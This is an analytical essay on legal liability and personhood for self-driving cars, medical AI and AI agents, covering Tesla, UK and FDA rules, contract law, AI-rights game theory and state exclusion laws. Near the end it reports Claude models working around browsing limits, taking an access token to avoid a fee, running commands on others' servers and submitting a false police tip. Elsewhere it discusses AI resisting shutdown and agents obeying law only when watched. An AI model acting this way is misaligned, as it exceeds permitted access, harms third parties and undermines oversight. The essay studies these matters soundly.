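Some drivers may be unable to supervise a self-driving car at all, and they are also the people with most to gain from one. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman using the system to run errands and visit her family. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions, poor sight and memory problems make people "a poor backup for the software".

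Courts can disregard the label when someone sues. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding Autopilot, its simpler system, partly responsible for a fatal crash, even though a human was legally the driver. But a verdict comes years after the crash, while a duty to report small failures can reveal a pattern before anyone dies.

California has meanwhile tightened its rules for vehicles that legally count as autonomous. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) describes stricter permit and reporting requirements, along with requirements for a "safety case", which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. CDLLife (2026) reports that police can also send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous vehicle commits a moving violation. If a Tesla on Full Self-Driving runs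 a red light, the ticket instead goes to the person in the driver's seat.

### Britain creates two new roles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 splits the driver's job. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. It must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine this company or withdraw the authorisation, and hiding safety information can be a crime.

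The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge* while the system is on. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) explains that this person is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts, and must take over when the car gives proper warning. An earlier act, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

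If an authorised car runs a red light, the regulator pursues the company, and the person in the seat gets no penalty points. In a Level 2 car, running the light would be the driver's offence in both Britain and California.

Carmakers assign their own SAE levels, but under the Act only the government can authorise a car as self-driving. This prevents a company from claiming the status too early, but a manufacturer that would rather leave responsibility with drivers can still choose not to apply. To limit the benefit of doing so, the Act restricts the marketing of unauthorised cars as self-driving. The scheme has little track record. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the scheme fully into force in the second half of 2027.

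Soder and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, based on five levels of autonomy. Liability would rest mostly on the user at Levels 1 and 2, begin to shift at Levels 3 and 4, and fall more heavily on developers at Level 5. This fits the intuition that Fowler should not pay for eggs that Operator bought without asking him.

But the result would depend on who assigned the level. If OpenAI could set it by design intent, as carmakers do, it could point to the confirmation step and classify Operator as supervised. Fowler would then count as the supervisor of a purchase he never saw, because the confirmation step had failed. A scheme for agents would work better if someone other than the developer set the level based on how people actually use the product.

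### When is medical software a device?

Medicine also has a category in which software helps and a human remains responsible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical software mainly by its *intended use*, which it infers from what the company claims and how the product works. One company could sell three programs that deal with blood pressure and find them in three categories:

| What the program does | Category | What the FDA requires before sale |
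|---|---|---|
| Shows the wearer of a wristband how sleep and exercise affect her estimated blood pressure | General wellness product | Nothing, as a rule |
| Suggests a drug to a doctor, based on the patient's records, and explains why | Exempt decision support | Nothing, if it meets four conditions |
| Tells a patient that she has high blood pressure and should change her dose | Medical device | Usually clearance or approval |

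The four conditions for decision support come from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the reasons for them independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. Under this last condition, much as at Level 2 in driving, the human remains responsible because he or she is supposed to check the software.

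In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance that made the exemption easier to use. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for emergencies generally remains a device, because a doctor has no time to review its reasoning.

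The change is sensible in simple cases, since inventing a second option to fill out a list would help nobody, but it makes the doctor's review more important. A doctor with fifteen minutes per patient may accept a single confident recommendation without reading the explanation, and a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA's condition is that the doctor is able to check the recommendation, which is much easier to establish than whether the doctor actually checks it.

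### Software that prescribes

Other proposals would remove the need for a doctor. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. The state concerned would have to authorise the system, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise it as a device.

Like the 2016 letter to Google, the bill applies a word that legislators wrote for people to software, and it leaves a similar gap. A medical board can suspend a careless doctor's licence, but that threat doesn't deter software. The bill would not make the AI a legal person, and it doesn't name the company or person responsible for a bad prescription, so each state would have to decide who that is.

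Utah is running trials instead of changing the definition. Its AI office can agree to relax particular rules while a company tests a product. Under one agreement, announced in January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for people with chronic conditions. Renewal is a fairly modest step because a human has already chosen the drug.

A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and that supervision loosens in stages:

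| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

This resembles the training of a junior doctor, who gets more independence as a supervisor gains confidence. How much confidence 100 patients can justify depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, and the physician catches every mistake he or she reviews. The chance that no mistake appears among the first 100 patients is:

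(1 − 1/200)^100 ≈ 0.61

So the AI would probably pass the first stage with a clean record. After 500 patients, the chance of a clean record falls to about 8%. If the company then treated 100,000 people, an error this common would affect about 500 of them. The stages are therefore likely to reveal frequent mistakes but miss rare ones. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm, but stages of this size would include far too few patients for a drug that could kill one in 1,000.

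### Approval or a licence?

A medical device and a doctor both go through checks, but at different times and of different kinds.

| | Medical device | Licensed prescriber |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The manufacturer | The individual professional |
| Main check | Evidence about a specific use, before sale | Education, exams and supervised practice |
| Scope | The approved use | Broad, limited by professional standards |
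| After a mistake | The manufacturer reports serious problems and may have to recall the product | The board may discipline the professional, and the patient may sue for malpractice |
| After a change | A significant change may need a new FDA review | Professionals keep learning without a new licence |

It makes sense to check software for mistakes before sale, as device approval requires, because every copy of a faulty program may make the same mistake, whereas a doctor with a bad habit harms only his or her own patients. But the check is weaker than the word "approval" suggests. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

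Licensing suits work that nobody can specify in advance. A medical board tests doctors on only some diseases and assumes that those who pass can reason about unfamiliar cases and will recognise when to ask for help. Neither assumption is safe for an AI system, which may do very well in an exam and then fail on a case that a student would find easy. An update can also change the system's behaviour overnight, far more abruptly than a doctor's behaviour usually changes after licensing.

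The strongest arrangement would combine FDA review with state licensing, and the Schweikert bill is at least an attempt at this. The FDA would look for faults that affect every copy of the software, and the state would supervise how it performs with real patients. The licence would have to bind the company rather than the software.

Utah's staged supervision also raises the question of whether the FDA should treat the software as a medical device. While a physician approves every prescription, a company could argue that its software is exempt because it only supports a professional's decision. It could no longer argue this once the AI prescribes alone, so a product could lose its exemption without any change to its code. Software that examines photographs of a patient's skin fails the exemption's condition on medical images even with a physician's approval. The company could reply that its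 AI is practising medicine, which states regulate, and is not a device at all. There is some merit in describing the AI either as a device or as practising medicine.

### Do firms choose the label with fewer duties?

Companies argue for categories that are regulated more lightly, as Tesla did in detail in its California filings. Tesla had already taken this position in an earlier statement, quoted by Kelley Blue Book, which said that it did not expect improvements that would "shift the responsibility for the entire dynamic driving task to the system", so Full Self-Driving would stay at Level 2. Meanwhile, Tesla was telling customers in its advertisements that the person in the driver's seat would not have to do anything.

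In a medical example, the wearables company Whoop sold a wristband feature that estimated blood pressure and described it as a wellness product. In July 2025 the FDA sent Whoop a warning letter, arguing that such estimates are inherently linked to diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device whatever the company called it. Six months later, new FDA guidance accepted that some non-invasive wearables could estimate blood pressure as wellness products, provided that companies did not offer the readings for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA had moved towards the industry's position, probably not because sensors had improved in so short a time.

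The two cases suggest that companies describe a product one way to customers and another way to regulators when the two audiences reward different things. Neither case proves that a company made its product less capable, or held a feature back, to avoid regulation. Tesla's system did need supervision, so Level 2 was also the accurate label.

Some companies accept a more heavily regulated category because it lets them sell something more valuable. Waymo accepts permits and trip reports so that it can run taxis without paying drivers. Nolla Health submits to physician review because it hopes eventually to prescribe without it. Tesla weighs the same tradeoff and makes different choices in different places. In the filing that defends the Level 2 label for its California rides, it calls its service in Austin, Texas, "autonomous".

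Regulators can change a system's name without changing its category. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but still sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in America. The European name should give drivers a better idea of their job, but it doesn't give regulators any more crash data.

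Tesla aims to offer an unsupervised version of FSD in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only where its robotaxis operate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). If owners no longer have to watch the road, the Level 2 label will no longer fit, and Tesla will have to report minor crashes to NHTSA that it can now leave out. If Tesla keeps a nominal duty to supervise in a car it sells as not needing supervision, that would be much stronger evidence that it chooses the label based on the duties that come with it.

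## Would treating AI agents as legal actors make them safer?

Utah lets software prescribe acne cream and Britain plans to let it drive, but the legal duties still fall on people and companies. Some lawyers and philosophers want the law to treat advanced AI agents as *legal actors*, with duties, rights or both of their own. Contract law has dealt with software that acts on its own for longer than most areas of law, and it still binds a person or company to the result.

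### Software that makes contracts

The US Uniform Law Commission drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The act recognises "electronic agents", programs that people use to start or answer transactions "without review or action by an individual". Two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no human has read the terms.

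An electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because it is not a person. In their official comment, the drafters call it a tool and say that whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise accepts a contract made through an electronic agent only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

In a comment written more than two decades before ChatGPT, the drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they also anticipated AI that learns from experience and rewrites its own instructions. They left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly, so a court could probably apply the term to Operator without a new statute.

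UETA's rule on mistakes fits AI agents less well. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 in an online shop can cancel the order if the shop's program gave no chance to correct the error and the customer promptly reports it and returns the goods. The act has no matching rule for Fowler's case, in which he made no typing error and his own agent bought the eggs.

A Singapore case shows how hard such mistakes can be to undo. In April 2017, a fault on the Quoine exchange led trading software belonging to the firm B2C2 to sell cryptocurrency there at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but B2C2 sued and won in Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Because the software always gave the same output for the same input, the majority asked what its programmer had known, and found he had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake. This test fits a language model poorly,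 because no programmer chose its behaviour in advance.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Instacart had no reason to suspect that an order for a dozen eggs would surprise Fowler, so he would still have to pay. If Operator had ordered 10,000 eggs for one household, he would have a good chance of getting out of the contract.

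Companies are responsible for what their software tells customers, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* illustrates. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly said that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a British Columbia tribunal in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

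The airline's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. Recognising AI agents as legal actors would therefore not automatically release the companies that use them from liability, though a badly written statute could.

### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots and civil law by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Its supporters worried that victims would be unable to show which human was at fault when a robot learned its behaviour after leaving the factory.

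In an open letter in April 2018, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and AI objected to the proposal to give robots a legal status. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and drew too heavily on science fiction. They also argued that none of the available legal models worked. If the status were modelled on that of human beings, robots might gain rights to dignity or pay. If it were modelled on that of companies, people would still have to direct the robot, which the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

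The letter's technical objection looks weaker now that AI agents plan and complete long tasks by themselves, but its legal objection does not depend on what robots can do. The Commission never proposed the new status. Its expert group on liability advised in 2019 that the status was unnecessary, and Parliament agreed in October 2020. The EU eventually extended product liability to software instead.

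### Keeping people liable

Four proposals now compete, and they differ on who would have the duty and on what is supposed to make the AI behave.

| Proposal | Who has the duties? | What rights would the AI have? | What is supposed to improve safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people liable | Developers, deployers and users | None | Those who can fix the AI pay if they don't |
| Legal duties for AI | The AI, backed by duties on people | None needed | The AI refuses illegal instructions |
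| Limited rights | The AI, and people too | To own property, make contracts and sue | The AI has something to lose |
| Grading by autonomy | Users at low levels, developers at high ones | None | Duties follow control |

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued for keeping people liable in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, since it has already done so for companies. They worry that people would use the new legal person to avoid liability themselves. One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, an organisation that governments created to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and the British courts held that creditors could not recover its debts from the member states.

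Making an AI agent a legal person could leave the people it harms with little compensation. Suppose a company sets up an agent as a legal person with $10,000 in its account, and the agent causes $1 million of damage. If the company is not also liable, the victims recover 1% of their losses. The law could require the agent to carry $1 million of insurance, but it could require the same of the company without making the agent a person.

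Keeping people liable is also difficult when liability depends on what somebody intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards, such as whether an action was reasonable, or ascribing intentions to it as a legal convenience. The people and companies who build and use it would remain responsible. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human worker with a program.

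*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) raises the main objection, which is that if an advanced agent commits a crime nobody ordered or foresaw, it could be hard to prove that any particular person was at fault. Strict liability solves much of this problem, and the article accepts that it may be enough for today's language models. But strict liability would not help if the agent had escaped and its developer was bankrupt or unknown.

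### Duties without rights

Liability is imposed only after harm occurs, and it deters only people who fear having to pay. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They argue that the law can place duties on an agent without making it a legal person or giving it any rights. An agent that can read and reason about a statute can use it as a guide, whether or not a court could punish the agent.

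O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about government. A leader who wants to break the law usually needs help from officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. An obedient workforce of "AI henchmen", as the researchers call them, would remove that obstacle. They therefore want governments in particular to use only agents that have been shown to follow the law.

Most software has nothing to lose from a penalty, so O'Keefe and colleagues rely on training and testing to make the agent comply, and people face the legal consequences if they deploy one that doesn't. The proposal therefore depends on whether tests can detect an agent that obeys the law only when it expects to be monitored.

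An agent that obeys the law can still do harm if the law is unjust. An agent that followed South African law in 1960 would have helped officials enforce racial classification. Even in a democracy, statutes conflict and lawyers disagree about their meaning, so an agent that refused every request of doubtful legality would be little use. Training an agent to avoid a short list of serious crimes, and testing whether it does, would be easier than training and testing it to obey the law in general.

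### A reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider future AI systems that have different goals from humans and can plan well enough to be dangerous. Under present law, people can switch such a system off, retrain it or take whatever it makes. This would give the system a reason to attack people first, and people who understood this would have a reason to attack even earlier.

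Their argument uses a game with two players, humans and AI. Each can hold back or attack. An attack by humans could mean shutting the AI down, and an attack by the AI could mean taking away humans' power to shut it down. The payoffs are illustrative, since only their order matters. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
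| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and the AI face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If humans hold back, the AI gets 3 for holding back and 5 for attacking. If humans attack, it gets 0 for holding back and 1 for attacking. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by holding back.

A promise to leave the AI alone would not change much, because humans could break it whenever that suited them. Salib and Goldstein instead propose rights to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits over injuries. With these, humans and AI could trade, and an attack would cost the attacker all the future gains. Suppose trade is worth 1 to each side every year, and each year there is a 90% chance that it continues for another. The expected value of trade is:

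1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Mutual peace is now worth 3 + 10 = 13 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5. If each expects the other to hold back, neither wants to attack. But if each expects an attack, attacking first is still better, since it yields 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. With these numbers, a player should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

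The result depends on how long the AI expects to be around. If the yearly chance of trade continuing falls below 50%, peace is worth less than 5 and the original problem returns. Developers often replace a model within a year, so a model that cared only about its own trading would have little future to protect. But a model that cared about a lasting goal might expect its successors to carry on.

If an AI became strong enough that a successful attack was worth 20, a peace worth 13 would not stop it. Legal rights could help it become that strong, because an AI that owns property can buy more computing power. AI Frontiers raises this risk, and adds that one company could create huge numbers of digital persons by copying an agent. Copying would be far more dangerous if the copies could vote. Salib and Goldstein's proposed rights do not include voting, but copies could still pool their money.

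Retraining is a harder problem, because changing an AI's goals against its will counts as an attack in the game. For the AI to trust that peace will last, its developer would have to give up at least some power to retrain it or shut it down, which are two of the main ways to correct a dangerous system. If developers kept that power, the AI's contracts would give it little security. The proposal is therefore inadvisable while humans can still reliably correct an AI, and makes most sense once they no longer can.

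Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI would not have to be conscious to be a legal actor, just as a company does not. AI Frontiers points out that a court could punish a lawbreaking agent by cutting off its access to computing power. But companies respond to fines partly because their managers fear lawsuits and prison. For the punishment to deter an AI agent, the agent itself would have to care about losing its resources. Exclusion laws in four US states already rule out this approach by barring AI from legal personhood.

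### Grading agents by autonomy

Soder and colleagues give the agent no duties or rights, and divide responsibility among humans according to how autonomous the agent is. They define five levels of autonomy, based on how many kinds of task the agent can do, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can reach. A court could hold the maker of the model and the maker of the surrounding software jointly responsible, so a victim would not have to work out which of several developers caused the harm.

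The paper is less clear about when responsibility shifts from users to developers. In its summary, the shift begins at Level 3, but in its later discussion, users are still responsible at that level. Many office agents would fall at Level 3, since they plan their own steps but stop to ask for approval.

Soder and colleagues suggest that asking a user for approval could hand responsibility back to that user, provided they are able to step in. A developer could then protect itself by asking constantly, but someone who gets fifty requests a day will soon stop reading them. A court would need to consider whether users could realistically judge what they approved.

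The practical parts of the proposal are more convincing than its system of levels. Compulsory insurance, like Britain's for automated vehicles, would pay victims promptly, and records of the agent's actions would show who had control. Legislators could require both for all agents that spend money or contact strangers, without deciding which level each agent has reached.

### Microsoft's insiders

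Companies also classify agents when they write their own rules. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

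According to THE Journal, a technology publication, Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. This is close to O'Keefe's idea of duties without rights, except that Microsoft writes the rules and no court enforces them. It is also the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein recommend, because a model that must accept shutdown can't count on being able to trade in the future.

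The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might err or be compromised, and to ensure that an authorised person can always stop one mid-task. The comparison comes from computer security, where companies limit what each employee can open because even honest employees make mistakes and lose passwords. This approach treats the model as an agent in the technical sense, without requiring anyone to decide whether it deserves blame. But a human insider, unlike a model, fears dismissal or prison, so a company relying on this comparison needs tighter limits on the model than on its staff.

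Microsoft's other documents assign the duties to people. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* explains that the company's internal standard now has separate chapters for developers and deployers, with safeguards adjusted to what agents can do. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks "advanced autonomy" and "loss of control" as risks of a model, and counts resistance to shutdown as part of loss of control. Microsoft can therefore say that a model might deceive its operators and still make the company's own employees responsible for preventing this.

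### What happened on real websites

Microsoft's draft has not yet shaped a model, but its rule against workarounds addresses a problem Anthropic has already had. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models running commands on other people's servers, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

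Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police web form on 18 July. Its task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October.

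In Pennsylvania it is a crime to pretend to give police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it, and a court cannot convict Claude. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids this problem by focusing on whether the company took reasonable care. Anthropic ran an agent with incomplete instructions on random live websites and did not notice the false tip for ten weeks. That would be hard to defend if the tip had led detectives to pursue an innocent person. The police also addressed the company, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* quotes them as wanting AI companies to "take all appropriate steps necessary" to restrict their models.

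A duty on Claude to obey the law might not have stopped the tip. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, it failed to notice that real detectives might read its example, and an agent can't apply a law to a situation it has misunderstood. The duty would be more useful where the barrier was obvious. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database "without paying the fee". Anthropic calls most of the incidents "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

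An agent with the right to own money and make contracts could have paid that fee, but so could Claude if Anthropic had given it a budget and bound itself to the purchase, as UETA has allowed companies to do for years. The case for giving Claude its own property must therefore rest on deterrence, and the evidence for that is thin. In an assessment of earlier and more serious hacking incidents, Anthropic found that its models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given" and sometimes tried to stop. The systems in Salib and Goldstein's game, by contrast, pursue long-term aims of their own. Anthropic also found that when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked its target. A model that continues despite recognizing that risk might also disregard a fine.

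Grading agents by autonomy would not change who was liable for the tip, because Anthropic was both the developer and the user. If a customer had set Claude the same task, most of the responsibility would move from the customer to Anthropic, because an unsupervised agent that decides for itself what to do on random websites belongs near the top of any autonomy scale.

Knowing who had contacted them would have helped the police most, but Claude left the name and contact fields empty. If agents had to attach an identity to whatever they submit, the police could have called Anthropic the next morning. NIST's project on agent identity might make this possible. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification. Neither agent identification nor independent verification depends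 on making Claude a legal actor.

Researchers could test now whether legal incentives would work on an agent. Evidence may come from companies that AI agents run, according to AI Frontiers. In a smaller experiment, researchers could give identical agents a budget, fine half of them whenever they bypass a paywall, and compare how often each group does it. If the fines worked immediately, Salib and Goldstein's proposal would look more promising. If the fines worked only after the developer used them in training, the developer could get the same result without giving the agent any rights.

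## Do laws and companies treat AI as something that can be harmed?

A fine could deter an AI agent that cared about its money, even if the agent felt nothing. But people can wrong an AI only if it can feel, and some American legislators have tried to settle by statute whether it can. AI Frontiers counts twelve states where legislators have introduced *exclusion laws* since 2022. Most of these would bar AI from legal personhood, and some would also declare that AI is not sentient, meaning it has no feelings or experiences. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have each passed one.

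### Four short laws

Idaho's law was mainly about animals and nature. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) writes that Representative Tammy Nichols introduced it in 2022 after hearing from farming businesses that were worried about rights for livestock. Nichols also told colleagues that robots at a planned Texas brothel were about to get workers' rights. Liebman considers the sponsors' examples apocryphal.

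Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", a term that includes people in biology. Within a week she replaced it with a bill that said "nonhuman animals" and also protected the status of companies. Before the Senate vote, one senator said, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." The bill passed the Senate by 30 votes to 5. The law took effect on 1 July 2022 and is in the part of the Idaho Code about who can take part in a lawsuit.

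North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as AI. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting state statutes. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces that law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, plants, weather, astronomical objects and other things. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee that he had laughed when a constituent suggested the idea.

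Tennessee's law is the only one of the four that deals just with machines. Its sponsors had wider aims, set out in Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between AI and "God-created life", and the bill originally defined "life" and "human being" as well as "person". Legilist's *SB 837* shows that the Senate removed those definitions on 6 April 2026. The remaining text clarifies that "person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the bill became law later that month.

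None of the four laws declares AI non-sentient. Their immediate effect is small because AI already had no legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect will probably be to stop judges from recognising AI as a legal person later.

Laws that deny AI legal personhood also leave room for laws that protect it. Idaho denies personhood to cats, but its animal cruelty law still makes it a crime to torture one. A state could likewise ban cruelty to AI without letting AI sue or own property. Denying AI legal personhood therefore doesn't settle whether it is a moral patient.

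### What the longer bills add

Newer bills go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, combines several separate decisions:

| Subject | What the Ohio bill provides | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood | AI cannot be a legal person | Little, since it isn't one now |
| Sentience | AI is "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law | Nothing at once, but it could block later protection |
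| Marriage | Any marriage to an AI is void | Little, since no state allows it |
| Company office | An AI cannot be a director, officer or manager | Companies could not formally put an AI in charge |
| Property | AI cannot own anything, and its assets belong to whoever is responsible for it | Little |
| Liability | The owner or user is responsible for harm, and the developer may be liable for defects | Victims would know that they cannot sue the AI |
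| Safety | Owners must supervise risky systems, and owners or developers must report serious harm | New duties for people and companies |

The sentience clause would have almost no effect under current law. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a close reading of the bill's text, found no relevant use of "consciousness" or "self-awareness" in Ohio or federal statutes. If no legal duty depends on whether something is conscious, declaring AI non-conscious removes no duty. The clause would matter only if Ohio later passed a law protecting sentient beings in general and someone tried to apply it to AI.

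The safety duties are the most useful part of the bill, and they would work equally well without the sentience clause. But they are vague, and the bill doesn't identify the "relevant authorities" to whom companies must report. It also sets no fine, so the main sanction would be a lawsuit, in which a victim could use poor supervision as evidence of negligence.

The bill is also unclear about who has to pay. It defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. In the case of Fowler's eggs, either OpenAI or Fowler could be the owner, so a court would have to choose between them.

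Missouri's bill had nearly the same clauses, but a committee dropped the definition of "owner" and added "deployer" and "end-user" (Missouri House of Representatives, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*). The change at least separates a company that offers an AI system from its customers.

No bill with a sentience clause has become law. Ohio's bill had three hearings in late 2025, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists no vote on it. The bill will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends this December unless both chambers pass it. A Missouri committee approved that state's bill by 10 votes to 0, but the tracker Ungovr lists the bill as having failed when the session ended. Wisconsin's bill had one public hearing, in February 2026, and the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* shows no vote on it before the final adjournment.

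Oklahoma's bill covered personhood but not sentience. The House passed it by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. It stalled in the Senate, and BillTrack50's *HB3546* lists it as dead from 14 May. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that he may bring back some of his AI proposals in a new form. Bills in Washington and South Carolina copied Utah's list of excluded things but were not among the four enacted laws that AI Frontiers counted in September.

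Most of the sponsors are Republicans, but a Kentucky Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, announced a proposal that same month. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

### The sponsors' reasons

In May 2026, Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander published a report on the exclusion bills. A summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, gives four motives for the bills: religion, liability, child safety and opposition to legal rights for nature.

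Liability is the motive most relevant to safety. In Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), Claggett says he wants courts to hold responsible "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Maynard compares AI to a hammer in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, and says he wants to stop companies from shifting responsibility for accidents onto the AI. Air Canada tried to shift responsibility onto its chatbot in almost the same way.

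But the airline lost without any exclusion law, and California has banned the defence without taking a position on sentience. Michael Froomkin, a law professor, tells SAN that settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service would help more. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports on a bill that would treat chatbots as consumer products and could make providers strictly liable for harm to users. Strict liability would help an injured user far more than a declaration that the chatbot has no feelings.

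The child safety argument is weak. The Tennessee bill's sponsors mentioned teenagers who died after becoming attached to chatbots, but excluding software from the state code's definition of "person" is unlikely to make teenagers less attached. Age limits and crisis alerts address that danger more directly.

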